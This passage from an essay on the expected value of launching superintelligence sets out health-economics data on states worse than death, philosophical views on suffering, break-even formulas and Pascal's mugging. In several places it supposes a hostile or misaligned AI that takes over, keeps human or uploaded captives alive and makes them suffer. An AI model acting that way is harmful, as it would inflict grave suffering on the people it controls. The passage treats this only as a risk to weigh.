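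An older method allows much lower values. In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, participants chose between dying immediately and living for ten more years, first in the bad state and then, for the last x years, in full health. The value of the state is −x/(10 − x). Someone who would need nine healthy years to accept one bad year gives it a value of −9. Participants answered in steps of three months, so the lowest possible value was −39, for someone who needed nine and three-quarter healthy years to accept three bad months. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, note that this limit depends on the smallest unit of time that people can trade. With one-month steps it would be −119.

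Such numbers are hard to average, because one answer of −39 outweighs 38 answers of 1. Researchers therefore usually compressed the negative answers into a range that ended at about −1, using rules that Janssen and colleagues describe as arbitrary. The Canadian researchers replaced each negative value v with v/(1 − v), which turns −9 into −0.9 and −39 into −0.975, so two answers that differed by a factor of about four become nearly equal. Compression makes sense for a health service that needs a stable average, but it hides how much worse than death a person rated the state, which an individual needs to know to calculate D. The original −39 isn't necessarily accurate either, since a person who rejects every offer may be refusing to trade at all.

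### Values for the worst illnesses

Most published values come from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels for each of these, from no problems to extreme problems, so it can describe 3,125 health states. A person in the worst state can't walk, wash, dress or do their usual activities, and has extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression. Researchers ask members of the public to value a sample of the states and estimate the rest with a statistical model.

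| Value set | Value of the worst state | Share of states worse than dead |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 1997 (three levels) | −0.594 | 34.6% |
| England, 2018 | −0.285 | 5.1% |
| UK, in use since August 2026 | −0.567 | – |
| United States | −0.573 | 19.8% |
| France (converted from three levels) | −0.530 | – |
| Germany (converted from three levels) | −0.205 | – |

The British values for the worst state come from *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Vasan Thakumar, 2026), and the shares for the first two rows come from *Valuing health‐related quality of life*. The American figures are from *EQ-5D-5L measurement properties are superior to EQ-5D-3L across the continuum of health*, and the French and German ones are from *Predicting EQ-5D-5L crosswalk from the PROMIS-29 profile*. For the newest set, 1,200 adults each valued ten states, according to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*.

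On these averages, ten years in the worst state would cancel out between two and six years of full health. Some of that range may reflect real differences between countries, but the method used also affects the values. The English value is half the British one, and a review for the British government raised concerns about some of the interviews behind the English value. A year of full health is also slightly different from a good life-year, because ordinary health isn't full health. The average adult in England scores 0.891 on the new British scale, so each year in the worst state would cancel out about 0.64 years of ordinary health, compared with 0.567 years of full health.

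Averages also hide wide disagreement. The worst of the ten states in Janssen and colleagues' study had an average value of −0.104 and a median of 0, so at least half of the 121 participants did not think it was worse than death, while others gave it the lowest possible score. Oddly, the average of the negative answers barely falls as states become more severe. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, suggest that each person has a point at which a state becomes worse than death. As severity increases, more people pass that point, and their answers, only just below zero, pull the average back up. If so, one person's b could rise steeply with severity even when the group's average hardly changes.

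One experiment without a floor found a much higher exchange rate. In *Quality of Death*, Bryce, Loewenstein and colleagues (2004) asked 104 people in Pittsburgh to compare imaginary patients who lived for 80 healthy years and then died after a month in intensive care. One had moderate pain, no say in his surroundings or treatment, and no support for his family. Another had none of these problems. Participants could shorten the second patient's healthy life until the two lives seemed equally good. The median reduction was 8.3 months among all participants and 24 months among those willing to trade any healthy time.

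If the better month in intensive care was worth no more than a healthy month, the bad one was worth −7.3 months or less, so b is at least 7.3. It is hard to believe that people would give up seven healthy years to avoid one year of moderate pain in a hospital. Participants may have cared especially about how a life ends or about the patient's family, and 8.3 months may have seemed little to give up because it is less than 1% of 80 years. Still, the result shows that −1 isn't a natural limit on how bad people think a period of life can be.

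### What patients think, and how people adapt

Most people who rate health states in these studies are not living in them. For *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses* (2016), Emily Rubin, Anna Buehler and Scott Halpern interviewed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. All were at least 60 and had advanced cancer, serious heart failure or severe lung disease. The patients rated one condition at a time on a five-point scale from "worse than death" to "much better than death".

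The Penn Gazette reported that slightly more than half of the patients considered bowel and bladder incontinence worse than death, and a similar majority would have preferred death to depending on a breathing machine. Most rated being confined to bed, being confused all the time, relying on a feeding tube, and needing constant care as being as bad as death or worse. Yet none of these patients had any limit on life-sustaining treatment in their medical records.

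In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post on the blog of CHIBE, a University of Pennsylvania research center, Rubin advised against taking the patients' ratings literally. Asking about a single problem makes people concentrate on it and forget everything else in their lives. Most of the patients also weren't in the conditions they were rating, and people are poor at predicting how they would feel. They often adapt to conditions they expected to find intolerable.

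People who rate their own current health are generally more positive. Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues interviewed 414 patients at four American medical centers for *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (1998). On average, the patients thought a year in their current health was as good as 9.7 months in excellent health. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, but 69% would give up at most one month in 12 for excellent health. An earlier study, *Health values of the seriously ill*, found an average value of 0.73, or about 8.8 months per year, among 1,438 patients, about half of whom could expect to die within six months.

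Tsevat and colleagues also asked the relatives and friends who would make decisions for the patients to guess the patients' answers. These guesses overestimated how much time the patients would give up. The average error was small, at 0.05, but one in five guessed at least 0.25 too low, equivalent to three months in every year. A year later, the surviving patients valued their health slightly more than before. In the Los Angeles Times article *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say*, Tsevat suggested that adaptation might explain this, noting that an earlier group of patients with HIV had given stable answers even as their disease progressed.

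For D, this evidence suggests that people imagining a restricted life after a takeover, such as dependence on machines in a crowded shelter, would tend to overestimate how bad it would be. But adaptation has limits. In the same study of patients over 80, 6% would have traded a year in their current health for two weeks or less in excellent health. Patients with more symptoms of depression also tended to value their current health less.

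### Where the medical evidence stops

All these patients had doctors and nurses trying to help them, and could usually refuse treatment that kept them alive. People who find an illness unbearable can sometimes hasten their death, so they are less likely to be interviewed a year later, and others are too ill to take part. The patients who report having adapted are therefore a favorable sample. A captive whom an AI prevented from dying would be in a different position.

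Circumstances change people's judgments even when the medical symptoms are the same. *Does context matter?* asked people in three countries to choose between EQ-5D states, either with no background or as a patient with three months to live and limited support. The British answers implied that 12% of the states were worse than death with no background, and 25% with the bleak one. The share also at least doubled in Australia and Ireland. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of limited support from that of the short prognosis. But the EQ-5D has no questions about isolation, captivity or having no hope of release, and any of these could make life after a takeover much worse.

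Another gap is how b changes with duration. Most time trade-off studies use a period of 10 or 20 years and assume that b stays the same however long the state lasts. Attema and colleagues discuss states that people could endure for a limited time and that would become worse than death only if they lasted longer. For example, a person might think that two years in severe pain were worth living through, but that the next eight were bad enough to make the whole decade worse than death. Adaptation would instead reduce b over time. Studies tend to find that people give states lower values over longer periods, but the results are mixed, and none can show what happens over 1,400 years.

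### Whether happiness can make up for extreme suffering

Philosophers disagree about what b could be for the worst possible suffering. On one view, good and bad are symmetrical in principle, so for any suffering there could be an equally intense happiness that would make up for it. Shulman (2012) defends a version of this view in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, which considers minds running on extremely efficient computers. Shulman sees no clear reason why a given amount of energy couldn't produce as much pleasure as pain if someone designed the minds for one or the other.

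The worst human pains seem much stronger than the best human pleasures. One evolutionary explanation is that an animal can lose its whole future in a few seconds if it is badly injured, but can hardly ever gain as much from a single meal or mating, so it needs a stronger signal to avoid injury than to seek food. A designed mind wouldn't have to inherit this imbalance, and might feel pleasures far more intense than any human has felt.

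Knutsson (2017) agrees that designers could produce beings with more pleasure and more pain than humans can feel, but disputes that the two would be equally intense or take the same resources to produce. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* adds that there may be no common scale on which to compare their intensities. Even if there were such a scale, an equally intense pleasure and pain might not be equally important.

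Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* that pleasure and pain can be measured on a single scale because they are opposite sides of one dimension. That answers the doubt about comparing them, but it doesn't establish that the scale extends equally far in both directions. The Celsius scale, for example, extends thousands of degrees above zero but only about 273 below it.

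Even under symmetry, b could be well above 1, because the worst possible year could be far more intense than an ordinary year is pleasant. If technology could make a bad year cancel out 100 ordinary ones, b would be 100. But symmetry implies that technology could also make a good year 100 times as good, so a success lasting 1,400 years might be worth 140,000 good life-years instead of 1,400.

This helps a particular person only if they would get such a life and want it. Shulman's argument is about minds that someone could build, while the person taking the gamble has an evolved brain, whose worst possible pain is more intense than its greatest pleasure. They might need drastic changes to feel pleasure as intense as that pain, and might not be the same person afterward.

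A second view is that suffering counts for more than happiness, by a factor that may be large but is finite. Its main support comes from the choices people make. Many people would not accept an hour of the worst pain they have known in exchange for an hour of their greatest pleasure, which suggests the pain counts for more. But many would accept the same hour of pain for ten more years of good life, so they seem to think enough good can make up for it.

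Someone who believes in symmetry can reply that these choices show only that human pain is more intense than human pleasure. Then no extra factor is needed, because a pleasure as intense as the pain would be a fair exchange for it. This dispute has little effect on D for people with ordinary human brains, since b is large either way. It matters mostly for how good a technologically enhanced future could be. A harder problem for the second view is that the data don't determine whether the factor should be ten or 10,000, and people's answers to such questions depend heavily on how the researcher asks them.

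A third view is that no amount of happiness compensates for the worst suffering. A person in unbearable pain wants it to stop more than they want any future reward, and it is not obvious that anyone, including the same person on a better day, is entitled to overrule that judgment. Harnad, a cognitive scientist, writes that pain and pleasure are incommensurable and that "only pain matters morally". But Harnad mainly objects to subtracting one individual's pain from another's pleasure, and allows in the same commentary that people can calculate their own net welfare. The commentary is therefore weaker support for the view as a claim about self-interest.

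In the 2025 analysis of risks and disasters, Knutsson goes further and doubts that positive well-being exists. If it doesn't, a year of ordinary life has no positive value, and the good life-year can't serve as a unit. Even the longest possible life would be worth having only for the bad things it prevented or relieved. Knutsson also thinks it especially wrong to expose others to extreme suffering for a "pure benefit", one that doesn't reduce anything bad. Making an already comfortable life more pleasant might be a pure benefit, but curing a painful disease would not.

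A less extreme version of the third view accepts that ordinary happiness is good and can outweigh ordinary suffering, but holds that nothing can compensate for suffering above some threshold. D would then be finite for a miserable life in a shelter but not for the worst states.

The strongest reply to the claim that no pleasure could make up for terrible suffering is that hardly anyone lives as if it were true. People drive to concerts although a crash could leave them in terrible pain, and they want to go on living although any additional year might bring a terrible illness. If the claim were true, a concert would not be worth even a tiny additional risk of such suffering. Defenders can answer that evolution made people cling to life whether or not it was good for them. But evolution also gave people their horror of pain, so this argument casts as much doubt on that horror as on the wish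 to live.

The threshold is also hard to place. A thousand good years might make up for one pain, while no number of good years would make up for a slightly worse pain that a person could barely tell apart from it. Someone could avoid this by saying that the number of good years needed rises without limit as suffering approaches the threshold. That is coherent, but it means that D could already be enormous for states well below the threshold.

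For a person judging only their own interests, the easiest view to defend seems to be that a state worse than death is worse by a finite factor. This view fits both their fear of extreme suffering and the risks they willingly take. But it leaves the size of the factor open, and people who have never experienced the worst suffering can't easily judge what it should be.

### What could lengthen or limit a bad state

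The table shows how much D depends on both duration and b. The value of 100 is only an illustration.

| State | Years (y) | Good years cancelled per year (b) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst EQ-5D state, new UK value | 10 | 0.567 | about 6 |
| The same state, greatly prolonged | 1,400 | 0.567 | about 800 |
| A state at the usual floor of −1 | 1,400 | 1 or more | 1,400 or more |
| Much worse suffering | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
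| The same suffering, greatly prolonged | 1,400 | 100 | 140,000 |
| Suffering that nothing can compensate | Any | No finite value | No finite value |

Bostrom regards 1,400 years as a conservative estimate of how long people could live after a success, because superintelligence could also reduce deaths from accidents and infections. Uploads with regular backups could last far longer. An AI keeping a captive alive could use the same technology, and a captive under constant watch might have fewer accidents than a free person.

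The human body puts some limits on how intense suffering can be. People can lose consciousness under extreme pain, and a body under severe strain eventually fails. Constant distress can also dull as the brain gets used to it, or leave a person too confused to understand what is happening. Medicine could overcome some of these limits, but only with deliberate effort. A hostile AI might have a reason to make that effort, but an AI that neglected its captives would not, so under neglect b would probably remain closer to the values for known illnesses than to those for the worst imaginable suffering.

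For an upload, the limits would be part of a program that the operator could change. Restoring the upload from an earlier copy could also erase any adaptation. But if the changes went so far that the one suffering was no longer the person who took the gamble, D would stop growing.

Discounting would also limit D. At the 3% rate in Bostrom's middle case, 1,400 years count as only about 33, so the prolonged EQ-5D state would have a D of about 19 instead of 800. Someone who discounts the centuries they hope to gain has to discount the centuries they fear at the same rate. But at 3%, the 500th year of suffering has less than a millionth of the weight of the first, although it would be no easier to live through.

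## How a small probability changes the answer

A person with estimates of d, s and D can combine them in one calculation. Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching has only two outcomes after a launch, so it needs a third. The extension below is an illustration that uses Bostrom's figures but is not part of his paper. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* mentions that allowing for s-risks would be straightforward.

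### The extended formula

A person who takes the gamble gets 1,400 good life-years with probability 1 − d − s, nothing more with probability d, and a loss of D with probability s. The gamble is better than ordinary mortality if

(1 − d − s) × 1,400 − s × D > 40.

If death were the only danger, the gamble would be worth (1 − d) × 1,400, so its advantage over ordinary mortality would be (1 − d) × 1,400 − 40. A fate worse than death reduces this advantage in two ways. It replaces a success, which costs the person 1,400 good life-years, and it also brings a loss of D. A probability s of such a fate therefore costs s × (1,400 + D). The break-even probability is the value of s at which this cost uses up the whole advantage:

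s = ((1 − d) × 1,400 − 40) / (1,400 + D).

With d at 20%, the advantage is 1,120 − 40, or 1,080 good life-years. If D is 1,400, the break-even probability is 1,080/2,800, or about 39%. The table gives the result for other values.

| Probability of death (d) | D = 1,400 | D = 14,000 | D = 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 39% | 7.0% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 24% | 4.3% | 0.05% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 0.65% | 0.007% |

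The person should decline the gamble if s is higher than the figure in the table. If the fate lasts 1,400 years, the three columns correspond to each bad year cancelling out one, ten and 1,000 good years, respectively.

Unless death is already very likely, a fate that is only as bad as success is good must have a sizeable probability to reverse the decision. If the fate is 1,000 times worse, a probability of less than 1 in 1,000 is enough. As a rule of thumb, the gamble is worth taking if success is more than D/1,400 times as likely as the fate worse than death, provided the 40 years of ordinary mortality are small compared with what is at stake.

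The same rule is exact for cryonics, because the alternative is being dead. Story's trap objection leaves open whether cryonics is a good bet despite the risk. If the trap would be ten times as bad as a successful revival would be good, revival must be more than ten times as likely as the trap for cryonics to be a good bet.

The bottom row of the table has the lowest figures because a gamble with a 90% risk of death has an advantage of only 100 good life-years. At 97%, just below Bostrom's limit, the advantage is two good life-years, and a 0.07% chance of a fate as bad as success is good would outweigh it. When the risk of death is 20%, the fate would have to be about 1,000 times worse for the same probability to outweigh the advantage. Close to the limit, then, even a very small chance of a fate worse than death can make the gamble not worth taking.

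### Changing the assumptions

The table keeps d fixed, so raising s lowers the chance of success. A person might instead start with a fixed 20% chance of catastrophe and ask what share of catastrophes would be worse than death. If D were 1,400, the gamble would be worth taking even if every catastrophe were worse than death, because 0.8 × 1,400 − 0.2 × 1,400 = 840. If D were 14,000, the gamble would stop being worth taking once about 39% of catastrophes were worse than death. If D were 1.4 million, that share would fall to about one in 260.

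The break-even probability also depends on how many years of life people stand to gain. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen use the death rate of Americans aged 30 to 31 to estimate that people who stopped aging would live about 770 more years on average. With that figure, a D of 1.4 million and a 20% risk of death, the break-even probability is 0.04% instead of 0.08%.

A much better future would raise the break-even probability. If the bad outcome lasted 1,400 years and each of those years cancelled out 100 ordinary ones, the break-even probability at a 20% risk of death would be 0.8%. If each good year were also 100 times as good, as Shulman's symmetry would allow, it would be 40%. The dispute over whether happiness could be as intense as the worst suffering can therefore change the break-even probability by a factor of about 50, provided that the person would get such a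 good life.

### How bad the fate would have to be

Someone who has an estimate of s but not of D can turn the formula around. The gamble stops being worthwhile when D is greater than

((1 − d) × 1,400 − 40) / s − 1,400.

If d is 20% and s is 1 in 30,000, the informal guess about a bug that reverses an AI's aims, D would have to exceed 1,080 × 30,000 − 1,400, or about 32 million good life-years. If the fate lasted 1,400 years, each bad year would have to cancel out about 23,000 good ones. If each bad year cancelled out 100 good ones, the fate would have to last about 324,000 years.

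That guess covers only one cause, so s should be higher. The next table uses the earlier illustration's low, middle and high combinations for how likely a takeover is and how survivors would fare.

| Estimate | d | s | D needed to change the answer | Good years cancelled per bad year, over 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9% | 1 in 100,000 | 123 million | 88,000 |
| Middle | 21% | about 1 in 1,100 | 1.2 million | 850 |
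| High | 25% | 1 in 40 | 39,000 | 28 |

The worst health state in the EQ-5D, prolonged for 1,400 years, has a D of about 800, which is far too small to change any of these answers. A state in which each year cancelled out 100 good ones would have a D of 140,000 over the same period, which would reverse the decision for someone with the high estimates but not for someone with the middle ones.

These thresholds are slightly too high because the formula counts everyone who is neither dead nor worse off than dead as a success, including people living in mediocre conditions under a misaligned AI. If those people's lives were worth nothing, the middle threshold would fall to about 1.0 million, so this simplification matters much less than the uncertainty about s.

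### Choices about risky treatment

Patients sometimes face a choice with the same structure, when a treatment might save them or leave them in a state they would hate. *When is it considered reasonable to start a risky and uncomfortable treatment* (Zink, Horvath and Stadlbauer, 2021) reports a survey of 1,052 people, mostly Austrians and mostly health workers. Respondents imagined having a life-threatening disease and being offered an unpleasant treatment that was certain to save them but might leave them severely disabled and in need of long-term care. Of those who answered, 73% would accept only a low risk of disability, defined as 33% or less, and 6% would accept a risk above 66%.

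If refusing the treatment meant certain death, someone whose limit was 33% would consider the disability about twice as bad as recovery would be good, since 0.67/0.33 is about 2. A limit of 10% would imply nine times as bad. Both figures are far more extreme than the worst EQ-5D value. The respondents may have been thinking of the burden on their families, or may not have assumed that refusing meant death. Zink and colleagues also recruited them by email and on Facebook, so they do not represent the general public.

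Older patients are often cautious too. According to *Factors that predict outcome of intensive care treatment in very elderly patients*, 74% of a group aged 60 or over with limited life expectancy would decline a burdensome treatment if they expected to survive with severe functional impairment, and 88% would decline it if they expected cognitive impairment. Fewer patients chose treatment as the bad outcome became more likely, so they were weighing its probability and not simply refusing any risk of it.

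Other people would accept very poor odds. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* cites evidence that many Americans want life-saving treatment if it has at least a 1% chance of restoring them to a state they find acceptable. If the other 99% of outcomes were survival in an unacceptable state, accepting treatment would imply that they consider that state at most 1/99 as bad as recovery is good. But many may have assumed that failed treatment would end in death, and so that they had little to lose. Even so, people seem to differ too much for one break-even probability to apply to all of them.

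### Discounting and age

Discounting changes the values of all the outcomes unequally. At Bostrom's middle rate of 3% a year, ordinary mortality is worth about 18 good life-years and a success about 33. If the bad state lasts as long as the good one and each bad year cancels one good year, D is also about 33. With d at 20%, the break-even probability falls from 39% to about 12%.

A shorter version of the formula shows why. Let a be the value of ordinary mortality as a fraction of the value of a success, and let b be the number of good years that one bad year cancels out. If the good and bad states last equally long, the break-even probability is

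s = (1 − d − a) / (1 + b).

Discounting reduces the value of a success and the badness of a fate worse than death in the same proportion, so b stays the same. The value of ordinary mortality falls much less because its years come sooner. Without discounting, a is 40/1,400, or about 3%, but at a 3% discount rate it is 56%. Declining the gamble is then worth more than half as much as a success, so a smaller risk makes declining the better choice. With d at 50%, the gamble is worse than ordinary mortality even if s is zero.

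Age matters for the same reason. The table assumes a 20% risk of death and bad years that each cancel out one good year.

| Yearly discount rate | 60 years left | 40 years left | 9 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 39% | 40% |
| 1.5% | 15% | 20% | 34% |
| 3% | 7% | 12% | 29% |
| 5% | 2% | 6% | 24% |

Without discounting, age makes hardly any difference, because 9 and 60 remaining years are both tiny compared with 1,400. At a 3% discount rate, someone with 9 years left can accept about four times as much risk of a fate worse than death as someone with 60. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

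Older people have less to lose by dying, but a fate worse than death would be just as bad for them as for anyone else. If each bad year cancelled out 1,000 good ones, the break-even probability of such a fate at a 3% discount rate would be about 0.06% for someone with nine years left and 0.02% for someone with 40. The older person could accept a higher risk, but both would have to decline even if the probability were very small.

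These figures rest on Bostrom's assumption that people have the same chance of dying every year. But most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next ten, when discounting has the least effect. If someone could count on exactly 40 more years, then at a 3% discount rate ordinary mortality would be worth 23 good life-years instead of 18, and the break-even probability would fall from 12% to about 4%.

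Discounting can also make the gamble look better. If a mild but very long fate had a D of 1.4 million because it lasted 1.4 million years, a 3% rate would reduce its D to about 33 and raise the break-even probability at a 20% risk of death from 0.08% to 12%. Ordinary discount rates remove the problem for a fate that is bad mainly because it never ends, but not for one that is terrible from the beginning.

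For an upload, the result depends on whether the person discounts the future by calendar time or by the time they experience. Story imagines someone whose mind runs at 10,000 times normal speed in a tedious virtual world for 50 years, which feel like 500,000. If each experienced year cancels out a tenth of a good one, discounting by calendar time gives a D of about 26,000 and a break-even probability of 0.03%. Discounting by experienced time gives a D of about three and a break-even probability of 22%.

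### Diminishing value of extra years

People who value each additional year less than the one before have less to gain from a very long life. On the curve that Bostrom takes from health economics, a life of 1,400 good years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, rather than 35 times. If 40 years still count as 40, a success counts as about 555. The curve doesn't apply to negative values, so someone who uses it must decide how to count bad years. The table shows two ways to count them, for a 20% risk of death and without discounting.

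| How years count | D = 1,400 | D = 14,000 | D = 1.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count in full | 39% | 7.0% | 0.08% |
| Extra good years count for less, bad years in full | 21% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Extra good and bad years both count for less | 36% | 11% | 0.4% |

In the second row, caution makes the case for the gamble easier to overturn, because it reduces the value of the possible gain but not the badness of the possible suffering. In the third row, each additional amount of suffering matters less to the person than the last, so a very bad fate counts for much less. Some people may feel this way about a prison sentence that is already very long, but this attitude makes someone more willing to risk the worst outcomes, which is strange for a form of caution.

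Bostrom also tests an exponential curve that does work for negative totals, where each loss counts for more than the one before. With 3% discounting and bad years that each cancel out one good year, the curve lowers the break-even probability only from 12% to about 10.5%. If each bad year cancels out 100 good ones, it lowers the probability from 0.24% to roughly 1 in 16 million.

That second result shouldn't be taken to measure anyone's fear. Bostrom set the curve to match the size of the prize, and the loss here is 100 times as large. Extending the curve that far can turn small differences in how people value long lives into enormous differences in how they value terrible ones. In the health studies Bostrom cites, the first curve also usually fits people's preferences better.

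### Waiting for safer AI

A fate worse than death also gives people a reason to wait longer. In Bostrom's timing model, if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, a person with 40 years left should launch when it has fallen to about 19%. Suppose that one catastrophe in 100 would be worse than death, with a D of 140,000. On average, a person would then lose the 1,400 good life-years that a success would have added, plus the equivalent of another 1,400 from the 1% chance of the worse fate. Because this doubles the loss from a catastrophe, they should wait until the risk is about 9%, which takes another six and a half years.

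This assumes that safety work reduces the risk of fates worse than death at the same rate as the risk of death. If safety work mainly turned AIs that would kill people into near misses, waiting could reduce d while s stayed the same or rose.

### If D has no limit

For someone who believes that nothing could compensate for the worst suffering, D has no finite value and the break-even probability is zero. Any chance of such suffering then outweighs the prize, even if d is zero and s is one in a trillion. Many people see conclusions like this as a reason to doubt expected-value reasoning when probabilities are tiny.

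A fate that lasts forever lowers the break-even probability to zero only if the bad state can outlast the good one. If success could also last forever, the possible gain would grow along with the possible loss. In the shorter formula, *a* would shrink toward zero, so at a 20% risk of death the break-even probability would approach 40% if each bad year cancels out one good year.

A distant future may also have only limited value to the person who takes the gamble. Gustafsson and Kosonen consider the view that survival depends on psychological connections, such as memories, which weaken as a mind changes. If each year's self keeps 99% of the previous year's psychology, the next year counts 99% as much as this one, the year after about 98%, and so on. At a constant level of well-being, even an endless life is then worth only 99 years to the present person. This works much like a 1% discount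 rate, but later years count for less because the survivor is less connected to the person making the choice, not because that person is impatient.

With that rate of change, the break-even probability is about 25% if the risk of death is 20% and each bad year cancels out one good year. But Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that the total could keep growing if well-being improved fast enough to make up for the weakening connections. By the same reasoning, D could grow without limit if suffering became more than about 1% worse every year. An operator could also preserve an upload's memories, or keep restoring it from the same copy, so that the connection never weakened.

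Copying would raise D in another way. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that it is better for a person to have two simulations that each live happily for three years than one that lives happily for four, because the well-being of all the copies adds up. They start with the single simulation and add a second that lives happily for one year, which should not make things worse for the person. Taking a year from the first and giving two more to the second should then make things better.

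If suffering adds up in the same way, 1,000 captive copies would turn a D of 1,400 into 1.4 million, and the break-even probability at a 20% risk of death would fall from 39% to 0.08%. On a rival view, the person should treat having several copies as an equal chance of becoming each one. If all the copies suffered equally, D would then stay at 1,400 and the break-even probability at 39%.

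## Whether tiny probabilities should decide the matter

If D can be as large as one likes, any value of s above zero is enough to reject the AI gamble. But the same reasoning would rule out anything that someone claims leads to endless suffering. Someone could claim, for example, that a brand of toothpaste does so by a route nobody has discovered. No one can prove this false, so its probability isn't quite zero, and anyone who reasoned this way would have to stop buying the toothpaste.

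The forum post *How likely is it that AI will torture us until the end* argues this way about AI. It bases its case on a "non-zero probability" of an eternal hell, because nobody can be completely certain that it won't happen.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging", and Bostrom (2009) turned it into a short dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to reward him the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep the promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and he hands over the wallet.

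Pascal's decision reflects a view philosophers call fanaticism. *Expected Value Fanaticism* (Kosonen 2025) defines it as the view that any guaranteed good, however large, is worse than a chance, however tiny, of a large enough good. A fanatic would let one person die for a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people, because that saves ten people on average.

The AI gamble raises the same issue for suffering. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a "negatively reckless" person, who would choose many years of certain suffering over any chance, however small, of suffering for a sufficiently longer time.

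In another version of the story, the mugger threatens to torture simulated people unless the victim pays. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a firm policy of ignoring threats solves this version but not Bostrom's, where the mugger offers a reward. The policy also wouldn't help against a bug that reversed an AI's aims, because nobody would be making a threat.

### "Anything" to prevent it

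The person who started a forum debate about "worse than death scenarios" argued that anyone in such a scenario would rather die and would do anything to escape, so people should do anything to prevent one. The poster thought the extreme badness of these scenarios made up for their low probability, and accepted that this reasoning led to Pascal's mugging.

A commenter was puzzled by that last step, since people usually treat a resemblance to Pascal's mugging as a flaw in an argument. The commenter also saw a leap of logic, because someone can strongly prefer to avoid an outcome without being willing to do whatever it takes to avoid it, and other people don't have to adopt the extreme reaction of someone in an extreme situation. The poster answered that ignoring the experiences of one's future self feels like a betrayal.

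That is a good reason to count future suffering in full, but D already does so. The captive who would do anything to escape is certain to suffer, while the person deciding whether to gamble faces only a small chance of it. That person may also have a future self who enjoys 1,400 good years, and giving up those years to avoid the suffering, however unlikely it is, would betray that self too.

### One case under several rules

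Suppose that d is 20% and s is 1 in 30,000, the informal guess about a bug. Let D be 1.4 billion good life-years, which is the result if each bad year cancels out 100 good ones and the fate lasts 14 million years. Probably only an upload could last that long. The gamble is then worth

0.8 × 1,400 − 1,400,000,000/30,000,

or about −45,500 good life-years, compared with 40 for ordinary mortality. The table shows how other ways of choosing treat the same case.

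| Rule | Verdict | Value of D above which the person should decline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected value | Decline | about 32 million |
| Ignore probabilities below 1 in a million | Decline | about 32 million |
| Ignore probabilities below 1 in 10,000 | Accept | None |
| Nothing is worse than −1.4 million | Accept | None |
| Give the worst outcomes extra weight | Decline | about 13 million |

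### Ignoring small probabilities

In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton defended the simplest solution: treating very small probabilities as zero. Monton named this "Nicolausian discounting" after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714. Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion is high enough to dismiss the mugger, but s in the example is tens of billions of times higher than the threshold, so the rule doesn't dismiss it.

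To accept the gamble on these grounds, a person would have to ignore risks as high as 1 in 30,000, but people act on much smaller ones. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely guard or insure against one-in-a-million risks. That is roughly the chance of dying on a 500-mile drive, and wearing a seatbelt on such a drive doesn't seem fanatical.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that wearing a seatbelt takes almost no effort, so it doesn't show that people would give up a great deal for the same odds. This reply applies well to the AI gamble. Without the fate worse than death, the gamble in the example would be worth 1,080 more good life-years than ordinary mortality, so declining it is more like refusing ever to travel by car than like wearing a seatbelt.

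The same essay points out that a threshold gives odd results if people apply it to one small risk at a time. A driver could ignore the risk of each mile and never wear a seatbelt, although the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. The essay's solution is to add up repeated risks before applying the threshold. For AI, someone could divide s among 100 possible causes, each with a probability of 1 in 3 million, which is below a threshold of 1 in a million. The total, which is what matters to the person, would still be 1 in 30,000.

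Adding up risks doesn't solve every problem. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a person would accept a risk just below it of the worst fate imaginable to avoid a risk just above it of a mild headache. Beckstead and Thomas consider such a preference untenable. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests letting the weight of a probability shrink smoothly to zero as it approaches the threshold, which removes the sudden jump. But Barrington (2022) observes in *Deontological decision theory* that below the threshold, people become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. They would have no reason to cut a tiny risk of terrible suffering by 99%, even if doing so required no sacrifice.

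Another difficulty is that some gambles consist entirely of small probabilities that nobody should ignore, such as a lottery with millions of different prizes. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any procedure for handling such gambles leads either back to fanatical choices or to circular preferences.

### A limit on how bad anything can be

A second way out is bounded utility, which limits how good or bad an outcome can be. If nothing could be worse than −1.4 million good life-years, the possible fate in the example would subtract only about 47 good life-years from the gamble's value, and the person should accept the gamble. But Kosonen warns that a very large limit may not prevent choices that seem fanatical. In the example, the limit changes the decision only if it makes the worst possible fate less than about 23,000 times as bad as a success is good.

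There may be a limit to how much a mind can suffer at one time. A commenter on burrito's *Short, Extreme, Forgotten Torture vs Death* (2021) doubted that physical pain can vary by much more than a factor of 100 over a given period. That would cap b, but not the number of years. For the total to have a limit, later years of suffering would have to matter less and less. Beckstead and Thomas are especially skeptical of this because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

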